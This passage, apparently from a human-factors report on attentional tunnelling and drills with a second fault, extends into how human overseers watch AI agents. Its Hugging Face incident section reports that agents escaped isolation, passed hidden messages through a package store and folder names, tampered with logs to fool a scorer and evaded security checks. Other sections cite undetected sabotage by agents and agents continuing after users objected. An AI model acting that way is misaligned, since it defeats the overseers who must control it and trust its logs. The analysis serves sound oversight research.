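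Removing a display is harder to justify in a real control room. The operator may be staring at it for a good reason, and losing it for a few seconds could matter during a delicate manoeuvre. A flash or a message at the edge of the display seems safer until someone tests removal during tasks where looking away is dangerous.

### Detecting tunnelling as it happens

A system that interrupts only people who are tunnelling must first recognise tunnelling. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe two gaze measures that could help. The first is the time since the operator last looked at a particular display. The second, proposed by Dehais and colleagues, compares quick, searching eye movements with looks longer than 240 milliseconds. A shift towards long looks could mean that the operator has stopped searching.

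It could also mean that the operator is reading something difficult and important. Mumaw and Billman also recount an experiment by Sarter and colleagues in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747 whose autopilot was in a mode that would keep it from descending on time. Four pilots made sure it was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing, though a gaze detector would have counted them as attentive.

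Other researchers try to detect tunnelling by measuring how irregular a body signal is over short and long stretches of time. In *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy*, Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues (2024) improved one such measure and used it to compare recordings of pilots in tunnelled and normal states. They judged the improvement by its *p* value, which indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference between the two groups. A low *p* value doesn't show that the measure can classify a single pilot accurately, because two groups can differ clearly on average and still overlap considerably.

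The measure can also be slow. With common settings, it needs at least 100 values at each timescale. The tenth timescale averages the signal in blocks of ten, so it needs at least 1,000 values from the original signal, which would take more than 13 minutes to collect from a heart beating 75 times a minute. An eye tracker produces values much faster, so the delay would be less of a problem.

Brain recordings can show a response within a fraction of a second. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, recruited 120 people for two laboratory experiments and found that one early brain response was related to how quickly people detected a visual alarm. But this correlation comes from recordings averaged over many trials, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than 40 usable trials in any condition. Participants in the first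 experiment also sat in a shielded, soundproof room wearing a cap of 64 electrodes. To be useful in a control room, a recording would have to show whether an operator had noticed a single alarm while moving and talking.

In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* (2019), Dehais, Roy and Scannella report that thirteen pilots in a moving flight simulator missed 58% of the alarms in the difficult scenario. A computer could distinguish missed alarms from heard ones using the pilots' brain responses, with an average accuracy of 72%.

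That is better than guessing but probably not good enough to act on. Suppose operators miss 10 alarms out of 100, and the detector is right 72% of the time for both missed and heard alarms. It would flag about 7 of the 10 missed alarms, along with about 25 of the 90 that the operators had heard. Fewer than one warning in four would be correct, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. The detector could still be useful if it only repeated the alarm, because an unnecessary repeat does little harm on a quiet day, but during an alarm flood the repeats would give operators even more alarms to deal with.

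For now, a control room would probably gain more from a simple timer on each critical display that alerts the watcher when nobody has acknowledged the reading for a set number of minutes. This requires no sensors on the operator and no guesses about anyone's state of mind. The watcher should have to report the value and whether it is rising or falling, not just press a button.

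## Testing the watch with drills that contain a second fault

An organisation can check whether its alarms, staffing and procedures work together by staging an emergency in a simulator and starting a second fault partway through. NASA's *Training for Emergencies* reports that participants at a NASA symposium asked for this kind of practice, in realistic sessions with several failures in real time, instead of the "canned" exercises that pilots must pass.

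### Building the drill

The first event should be a familiar emergency with enough steps to keep the crew busy until after the second fault becomes dangerous. If the crew can't cope with the first event, the drill will be a poor test of how well they watch the rest of the plant. A good time to start the second fault is when the crew has nearly finished a repair, because people in the fire-fighting experiment were about four times as likely to stay with a job when it was almost done.

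Timing should start when the second fault first shows on a display, which may be minutes after the instructor triggers it. To find that moment, the instructor can run the simulator beforehand with only the first fault, then with both, and note when the displays begin to differ. The deadline for acting is the time at which serious harm would begin, minus the time needed to prevent it.

The fault should also appear whatever the crew does. In *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, Kinney (2018) tried to cause an unexpected stall in a flight simulator by suddenly changing the wind. Only 13 of the 22 pilots got the stall warning, so she had to leave the other nine out of that part of the analysis. An organisation with six crews has too few to lose results like this.

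Nobody in the crew should know that a second fault is coming. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, called people out of classes at a police academy to do "another scenario", which was a normal part of the day. When asked afterwards, nobody reported hearing any details of the scenario beforehand, although the testing took three years. They also replaced each officer's weapon with an inoperable one, so that a surprised officer couldn't shoot the actor. A plant should likewise keep these drills in a simulator and agree on a phrase that means a real problem has occurred.

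Giving some crews the same second fault during a routine shift provides a useful comparison. *An Examination of Inattentional Blindness in Law Enforcement in High Stress Situations* describes a similar one, in which police officers watched a video of an active shooter while a large black suitcase stood in a hallway, and one group had a more demanding viewing task. If crews on a routine shift also miss the fault, the display or the alarm is probably the cause, and extra staff for emergencies may not help.

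### Scoring one drill

The scorer needs to record four times, each defined before the drill: when the fault became visible, when somebody looked at it, when somebody mentioned it and when somebody acted on it. In this invented example, the inlet valve of a storage tank sticks open while a crew is dealing with a failed cooling pump.

| Entry | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump fails | 0:00 | Simulator log |
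| Tank inlet valve sticks open | 10:00 | Simulator log |
| **Shown:** tank level leaves its normal range on the overview | 11:30 | Simulator log |
| **Looked at:** an operator looks at the tank level | 13:10 | Eye tracker |
| **Spoken of:** "Tank level's high" | 16:40 | Voice recording |
| **Acted on:** an operator starts closing the backup valve | 19:50 | Simulator log |
| Deadline for acting | 21:30 | Overflow at 24:30, minus 3 minutes to close the valve |
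| Outcome | Caught, with 1:40 to spare | |
| Reports of faults that did not exist | None | Voice recording |
| Did anyone know about the second fault beforehand? | No | Questions afterwards |

This crew passed, but it took 8 minutes 20 seconds to act after the first sign. An operator looked at the level within 1 minute 40 seconds, so a more noticeable display could save no more than that. The longest delay, three and a half minutes, came between the first look and the first remark. The operator may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have blamed the failed pump for it. The instructor can find out which by asking during the drill, as described earlier, but the question would alert the crew and distort the later timings. For a crew's first surprise, it is better to ask afterwards.

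Those questions need a check for people who claim to have seen everything they are asked about. Simons and Schlosser asked about weapons and then about drug paraphernalia, although there were no drugs in the car. Nobody claimed to have seen any, which makes the reports of the gun more believable. An instructor could similarly ask about a fault that the drill didn't contain.

A site without an eye tracker may be able to measure attention more cheaply by having people acknowledge markers. Ulrich (2017) tested such a measure in *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures in Nuclear Process Control*, and it gave similar patterns of attention to eye tracking. The markers may themselves change where people look, so the measure is safer for comparing two displays than for estimating a miss rate.

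### What happens when people expect a fault

Repeated drills will make the watch seem better than it is, because people look for a second fault once they expect one. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 people who were not pilots each land a simulated aircraft twice. About ten seconds before the first touchdown, a truck began moving onto the runway. The researchers then asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway, which told the participants what to look for next time. On the second landing, a small plane flew across the runway.

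| Participant's job | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only, with automation flying | 85% | 45% |
| Steering, with automation controlling speed | 50% | 35% |
| Steering and controlling speed | 75% | 70% |
| All participants | 70% | 50% |

The people who were only monitoring improved most, probably because they had spare attention and now knew how to use it. Those flying manually barely improved. Each group had only 20 people. Everyone also saw the truck first, which may have made the plane easier to notice, but that would not explain why the monitoring group improved so much more than the manual group.

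A dedicated watcher's job is closer to monitoring than to flying, so repeated drills may overstate the watcher's performance more than that of the people handling the emergency.

Professional pilots also do better when they know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. Geven said this was because ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency.

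Kinney's thesis compared announced and unannounced failures directly. *Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* (Dolan, 2020), a news article about the work, reports that no pilot crashed after the announced engine failure, while 10 of the 22 crashed after the unannounced one. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times, but surprise may not explain all of it. The announced failure came soon after takeoff from a small airfield, and the unannounced one came during a flight along a lake, where it may have been harder to find a place to land. Kinney suggested landing difficulty as a possible explanation for the crashes in a companion experiment with university students.

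The stalls give some further evidence. Of the 13 pilots who got the unannounced stall warning, four wrongly reduced power and five failed to lower the nose. Dolan reports that nobody made either mistake in the announced stall. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, similarly found that 20 airline pilots who had all practised stall recovery in predictable scenarios had more trouble following the recovery steps when a stall surprised them.

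These pilots faced one failure at a time, so we can't tell from the results how many would have missed a second. The results are still a good reason to distrust pass rates from announced drills. Kinney's unannounced failures may not even have been complete surprises, because she randomised the order of the flights, so some pilots would already have had an announced failure that day.

Dolan also writes that pilots who landed safely after the unannounced engine failure tended to look longer at three of the instruments, but none of those differences was statistically significant. An instructor should therefore use gaze to work out where a response went wrong, and should not pass a crew for looking at the right instruments.

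### Whether skill protects

Simons and Schlosser ran the traffic stop mentioned earlier, in which 58 of 100 trainees and 25 of 75 experienced officers missed a gun. It is one of the better tests of experience because the unexpected danger was relevant to the job. An actor sat in a parked car with a realistic imitation pistol in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard. Participants had to approach the car and give the driver a ticket or a warning for supposedly failing to stop at a sign. Anyone who noticed the gun drew attention to it, so the researchers could usually score noticing from participants' actions.

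The trainees were only in their fifth or sixth week at the academy, but they had practised vehicle stops for four to eight hours. Simons and Schlosser suggest that experienced officers may inspect a car more efficiently, or may know the routine well enough to have attention left over.

The officers averaged 12 years on patrol, but those with more years were hardly more likely to notice the gun than those with fewer. This suggests that most of the benefit of experience comes early, perhaps once the routine becomes familiar. People who are bad at noticing danger may also leave the job. The researchers can't rule this out because they compared existing groups and did not follow anyone over time. In either case, the longest-serving operator may not be the best watcher.

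People missed the gun more often when the driver was hostile (51%) than when he was polite (44%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The hostile driver still obeyed every instruction, so he was a mild distraction compared with most emergencies.

Kinney found no significant difference in performance between university students, less experienced pilots and commercial pilots. Her groups were small, so experience may have had a moderate effect that she could not detect.

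Licensed nuclear operators and students ran the process about equally well in Ulrich's simplified nuclear simulator, Rancor, except that the operators did worse on the first trial, probably because habits from their own plants interfered. The operators better understood what was happening in the simulated plant. Students could therefore be useful for a cheap early comparison of two displays, but their results are a poor basis for estimating how often operators would miss a fault.

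Ulrich's result complicates testing operators on a simplified simulator. A second fault can surprise a crew for the first time only once, and if that happens in their first session, the test will partly measure their unfamiliarity with the equipment. The crew should therefore complete a few ordinary runs before the second fault appears.

### Whether to select or train for attention

In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Jipp (2016) studied whether some people handle consecutive failures better than others. She had 85 students monitor simulated displays similar to those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then an engine (EHS Today, *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory*, 2016). The students reacted more slowly to the second failure. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster to both, and their advantage was larger for the second.

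EHS Today reported that selecting and training staff could reduce cognitive lockup. This fairly describes Jipp's recommendation, but her experiment only partly supports it. She measured the students' abilities and related them to reaction times. She did not train anyone or compare a selected group with an unselected one.

The case for selection is the stronger of the two because the tests did predict who would react faster. But licensed operators have already passed exams and trained for years, so they may differ less in these abilities than students do. Jipp's participants were also monitoring for failures, and other evidence suggests that cognitive tests barely predict who notices an unexpected object. Selection is therefore more likely to speed up responses to faults people are watching for than to help them notice unexpected ones.

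Training is more doubtful because, according to Hults and colleagues, teaching people to notice rare events tends to improve their performance only on the task they practised and similar ones. A course of memory exercises may therefore mainly improve operators' scores on those exercises. Practising with second faults in a realistic simulator is more likely to help, although Jipp didn't test that either.

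### How many drills it takes

A perfect score in a few drills is weak evidence that a watch works. If the true miss rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a crew notices the second fault in all 10 drills, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. A crew that misses the second fault a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in 18.

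| Number of drills | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 58% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 8% |

An organisation that wants to claim a miss rate below 5% needs at least 59 drills with no misses, or 93 with one miss. These figures use one-sided limits; a two-sided range such as Wilson's would have a slightly higher upper limit.

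The drills must also be independent of each other, and repeated drills with the same crew aren't independent. A plant with six crews could run 60 drills by testing each crew ten times, but only the first drill for each crew would test how it handles a second fault it has no reason to expect. Even if all six crews caught the fault in their first drill, the miss rate for an unexpected fault could still be as high as 39%.

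A few drills are much better at exposing a bad watch than at confirming a good one. If crews miss the fault 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of six crews will miss it is about 95%. A single miss can reveal which display, instruction or handover the organisation needs to fix.

### What to do with only a few crews

Several sites with similar equipment could agree on the same scenario, deadline and scoring sheet, and pool their results. Six sites with ten crews each would provide 60 results from crews facing an unexpected second fault for the first time. One bad site among five good ones could go unnoticed in the combined rate, so each site should still look at its own misses.

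A site can also learn more from each drill by recording how much time the crew had to spare, which a count of passes leaves out. Six passes are more reassuring if every crew acted at least five minutes before the deadline than if one had only 23 seconds left, as one of the Halden crews did.

Later drills are still useful if the organisation reports their results separately from those of the first surprise drills. It can treat the later results as a best case, because a crew that misses a fault it half expects will probably do worse when it expects nothing. Casner's advice was "Change it up and sometimes take them by surprise." Most drills could have no second fault, and the rest could vary the fault and when it starts. The drills without a second fault also show how often crews report one that isn't there.

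Even after six perfect drills, a site with six crews should keep assuming in its safety case that crews will miss an unexpected fault about 40% of the time. If that rate is too high, the plant needs an automatic shut-off or other protection that works when nobody notices the fault.

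## Keeping human watch over AI systems during an incident

An *overseer* is a person whose job is to watch an AI system in use and intervene when necessary. A team of overseers may be dealing with one failure of an AI system, or with an outside emergency such as a network outage, when the AI's behavior changes in a different and dangerous way. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the team would notice this second problem. The miss rates in earlier sections come mainly from pilots, plant operators and clinicians, and nobody knows how well those rates apply to overseers.

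The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two groups could supervise the same *AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. Partway through, one agent would begin copying files it had no reason to touch. Only one group would be dealing with an obvious failure in another agent at the time. With about 40 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of people who missed the copying.

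### The nearest experiments

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched three automated displays. The automation could fail by raising a false alert or by not raising an alert when it should have. People overlooked missing alerts about 2.5 times as often as false ones, and they were worse at detecting failures when their workload was high. They also divided their attention about equally between the displays, although the worst was wrong 30% of the time and the best only 5%. The results suggest that busy overseers will have most trouble with a danger that the system doesn't flag, although high workload is not the same as an emergency.

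*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two others, where a comment explained the problem, and passed the check despite containing a defect in the last two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

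Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may therefore put people on guard for a short time. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers. Across the whole study, participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects both before and after the visible failure. They finished each task before starting the next, so they never had to handle one failure while watching for another.

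Developers who run several coding agents at once have to divide their attention in this way. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them, most of whom usually ran two to four agents. The developers needed to respond immediately to errors and requests for clarification, but these were the signals they most reliably missed. One described occasionally missing alerts while absorbed in a single session. The interviews don't measure how often this happens, but they suggest that attentional tunnelling occurs in this work even without an emergency.

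Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers tools that included a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and spent less effort keeping track, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly reports that a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A good dashboard can apparently help people keep up with agents without helping them judge what the agents have done.

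People can also disregard a danger that a system has pointed out. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, a miss rate that an emergency could not have raised much. Even when a monitor displayed warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

Human checks can still help. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The person did not necessarily miss the rest, because other agents may have caught them first. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person could see when a result made no physical sense.

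### What an incident does to a queue of alerts

Many overseers will probably work from a queue of alerts, as security analysts already do. Analysts can fall behind on an ordinary day. In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and reported that 83% were false alarms (quoted in Conklin, Gao and North, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, 2026). According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on their tools' scores. This leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

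An incident can leave most of such a queue unread. In an example with invented numbers, three reviewers each handle 20 alerts an hour and 60 arrive, so the team just keeps up. An incident then adds 240 alerts in an hour and occupies two of the reviewers, so the third can read only 20 of the 300. If nobody has ranked the alerts and the reviewer takes them in random order, an alert about a problem unrelated to the incident has a 20 in 300 chance, or about 7%, of being read in that hour.

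The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the remedies:

| Change | Alerts in the reviewer's queue | Alerts read in an hour | Chance that an unrelated alert is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 20 | 7% |
| Call in one more reviewer | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Put the incident's alerts in a separate queue | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Separate queue and one more reviewer | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Separate queue, with half of the unrelated alerts stopped by pausing agents | 30 | 20 | 67% |

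Separating the queues helps more than doubling the number of people reading the mixed one, but it works only if the team can tell which alerts belong to the incident. If the incident masks a second danger, the alert for that danger will be among the 240 alerts that the two busy reviewers are working through.

A danger that produces several alerts is easier to catch. If it puts five alerts in the mixed queue, the reviewer has about a 29% chance of reading at least one. But the reviewer may read an alert without recognising what it means, so all these figures are upper limits on the chance of noticing the danger.

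The team would also have trouble recovering. After an hour, 280 alerts remain unread. When the incident ends, the three reviewers can again read 60 an hour, but 60 new ones arrive in that time, so the backlog never shrinks. Adding a fourth reviewer would clear it in 14 hours. A manager who staffs a team to match its average workload should decide in advance who will read the backlog, because it may contain an alert about the second danger.

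### What responders noticed late at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and looking for ways to solve its tasks. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

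| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing the network. Responders trace it to a hacking test and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the software store unavailable. Responders discover that it has been taken over, shut it down and revoke the agents' credentials. |
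| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to pass messages and a new way onto the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |

Responders found the message board a week before the outage of 4 July. On-call staff judged that the test could continue. During the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. The on-call decision looks like a misjudgement of urgency, and the leaders' ignorance suggests poor communication. OpenAI does not report that the outage distracted responders while a second danger grew, and the dates give little support for that explanation.

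The repairs also addressed the software more than the agents' behaviour. OpenAI removed a shared password-like credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. One day after the tests resumed, agents were passing messages again, this time by writing them into folder names. After fixing the route an agent used, a team should therefore check whether the agent is trying to reach the same goal another way.

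OpenAI first detected the activity six days after the break-in ended. This delay doesn't show that overseers were distracted, since they may have had no clear signal to notice. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but the test ran without them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had detected the attack and ended it two days later, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, but did not know who was behind it.

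The independent investigation cannot show what the responders were paying attention to. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how the agents behaved. OpenAI limited their study to a period ending on 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so it did not cover the days before OpenAI noticed. Showing that the responders were preoccupied would require knowing who saw each alert, when, and what else they were doing.

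### When someone stages the first incident

An attacker can create an emergency to keep people busy. For example, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic so that legitimate users can't reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in *Understanding and Responding to DDoS Attacks*, a guide released with the FBI in October 2022, that attackers may use a DDoS attack to divert attention from more harmful acts, such as stealing data. It advises victims to watch for other intrusions throughout the attack.

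The guide gives no figure for how often this happens, but even the possibility changes the risk calculation. Earlier sections treated a second danger as a coincidence, a consequence of the first event or a result of the response. With a staged incident, someone deliberately times the second danger for when overseers are busiest. A planner can't estimate the chance of both events by multiplying their separate probabilities, because the events are no longer independent. In security work, it seems sensible to assume that any large, conspicuous incident may be hiding a less obvious one, and to assign one person to look for it.

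*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines how someone could attack the people overseeing an AI system. It uses a standard list of six cybersecurity threats: false identities, tampering, untraceable actions, leaks, denial of service and gaining excessive privileges. An attacker could steal an overseer's login, bribe or threaten the overseer, or cut the connection needed to stop the AI. The paper also covers threats from the AI, such as an agent that uses an overseer's credentials or alters the logs.

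Ditz and colleagues' countermeasures include intrusion detection, encryption, training and simulated attacks on the oversight system. These are established practices in cybersecurity, but the threat model is theoretical, and they did not test it on a working oversight team. Its denial-of-service threats concern networks and software, so a team that uses the model should add the overseers' attention to the things an attacker can exhaust.

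### Proposals for organising oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as *signal detection*, which means distinguishing signs of danger from harmless variation. They say overseers can do this only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers must also be able to act and have an option that is practical in the circumstances.

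These conditions closely match the chain from signal to action, but none specifically covers ranking a new problem against the current one. A team could therefore meet them all and still lose time to cognitive lockup.

The theory behind the framework can separate two reasons why overseers might miss more during an incident. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well a person distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones:

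*d′* = *z*(share of dangerous actions flagged) − *z*(share of harmless actions flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an overseer usually flags 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones. Then *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. During an incident, the same overseer flags only 50% of the dangerous actions.

- If the overseer now flags 2% of the harmless actions, *d′* is still about 2.1. The overseer can tell the two apart as well as before, but wants more evidence before speaking up. A clear instruction to report doubtful cases may be enough.
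- If the overseer still flags 10% of the harmless actions, *d′* has fallen to about 1.3. The overseer has become worse at telling them apart, and probably needs less work or a better display.

A team that counts only misses cannot distinguish these cases, which is another reason to record false reports in drills.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a planning template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This is a good sign that the template helps people plan, but it doesn't show that overseers who follow the framework catch more failures.

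Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to how busy the operator is. Their example is a submarine technician who looks after weapons systems and a network of nearly a thousand devices. A computer would estimate the technician's workload from the submarine's own data, such as its depth and how many other vessels it is tracking. When the workload is high, the computer would hold back low-value alerts. It would separately estimate the risk of a cyberattack from whether communications links are open, and lower the threshold for showing alerts when that risk is high.

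Like alarm suppression in a refinery, this could hide the only sign of a second danger. The designers would keep every hidden item for later audit and have operators review a sample, but in an emergency that may be too late. An attacker could also stage an emergency to raise the workload estimate, so that operators see fewer alerts when it suits the attacker. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, which they call a hypothesis. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which proposes another way to sort security alerts, describes an experiment with 40 people but leaves it to future work.

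### How overseeing AI differs from running a power plant

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, includes cases in which agents completed harmful actions faster than anyone could reasonably have reacted. Agents also write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens, or word fragments, a second, six to nine times the roughly 5.3 an adult reads. Even a perfectly attentive overseer would be too late to stop the fastest actions, so designers need to block them or require approval beforehand.

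Agents can also far outnumber overseers. Greenblatt puts the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident at about 1,200. Three overseers who split the agents between them and spent ten seconds on each would need over an hour to check them all once, and ten seconds would rarely be enough to judge what an agent was doing. At this scale, overseers must work from summaries and alerts, so they depend heavily on the person or system that decides what to include.

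AI agents have no settled equivalent of a nuclear plant's critical safety functions. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. A team could still watch a few conditions that should hold whatever an agent is trying to do:

- Agents have no internet access beyond what the team has approved.
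- No agent has administrator rights or credentials that the team did not give it.
- Agents communicate only through approved channels.
- The logs are complete, and agents cannot change them.
- The overseers can stop every agent, and have recently checked that they can.

Agents at OpenAI broke the first three of these conditions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An overseer who treated any violation as a reason to stop would not have needed to understand the agents' plan. But this list is a suggestion based largely on one case, and nobody has tested it. Agents could also do harm without breaking any of the conditions, for example by giving bad medical advice.

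Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent may act in ways that hide what it is doing. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to trick the software that scored their test. A log that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the agents cannot edit it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people. That is a reason to keep people looking at the agents' actual activity, although other agents may be more careful to hide from them.

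A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, but a team overseeing AI agents can often pause them without creating a physical danger. At the start of an incident, the team could pause every agent that isn't doing essential work, which would reduce the number of alerts and the chance of a second danger. This is easier for a research test than for a system that a hospital relies on. An agent may also not stop when told to. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 25 of 42 failed interventions in incidents with less autonomous agents involved an agent that carried on, or did more, after the user had objected. A team should therefore be able to cut off an agent's access without relying on the agent to obey.

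### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues explain that this is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The requirement does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

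A company could name an overseer for each system and still have nobody watching during an incident. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. An overseer with 300 alerts an hour and time to read 20 would be in that position. Before the rules start to apply, a company could run a drill in which its overseers handle one failure while a second system misbehaves. If they miss the second problem, the company will have time to change the staffing or limit what the system can do on its own.

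## Using an AI system as the second watcher

An organisation that can't spare a person to watch everything else during an emergency could give the job to an *AI monitor*, an AI system that watches another system, such as a refinery, a runway or another AI, and reports what looks dangerous. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* points out that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Software does not get tired or bored, and it can read every channel at once. At LaGuardia, the controller cleared the jet and the truck by radio, so a program that transcribed both clearances could in principle have caught the conflict, even though the radar system had lost track of the trucks.

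Garib and Kambhampaty (2025), in *AIRHILT*, built a simulator for testing such assistants. Their example assistant combined radio speech, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast. In preliminary tests, it took 7.7 seconds on average to give its first warning of a runway conflict, mostly because speech recognition was slow. The LaGuardia controller first told the truck to stop after about eight seconds, so a warning at that speed would have come at about the same time.

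Software also doesn't need to join the emergency response. But a crew with a capable AI system will be tempted to ask it for help with the primary event, just as it would be with a human watcher, and that request may change what the system reports.

### What models leave out when they have a narrow task

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four AI models on 64 written radiology cases. Each case combined one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung or a widened aorta. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8% to 53% of cases. When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, they never reported it.

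Shin measures the effect in each case as

gap = reported under the open instruction − reported under the narrow instruction

Each term is 1 if the model reported the dangerous finding and 0 if it did not. In a case with a nodule and a collapsed lung, GPT-5 reported the collapsed lung under the open instruction but left it out of the nodule work-up, so its gap is 1 − 0 = 1. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it both times, so its gap is 1 − 1 = 0. If a model misses the finding even under the open instruction, Shin excludes the case, because the model may be unable to recognise the problem. A model's overall gap is the average over the remaining cases. GPT-4o mentioned the danger in about 5 of the 64 work-ups, which gives a gap of 59/64, or 0.92.

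In a second test, Shin made 48 pictures by pasting a small yellow star or a translucent disc onto the left or right side of 12 chest images. Shin asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Dangerous finding reported in a nodule work-up | Star reported while counting ribs | Star reported when describing the image |
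|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |

The instruction to describe the image gave a strong hint, and GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none. Its 96% result therefore partly reflects a tendency to report objects. Shin later found that two of the scenes were duplicates and two were not X-rays, but excluding them barely changed the results.

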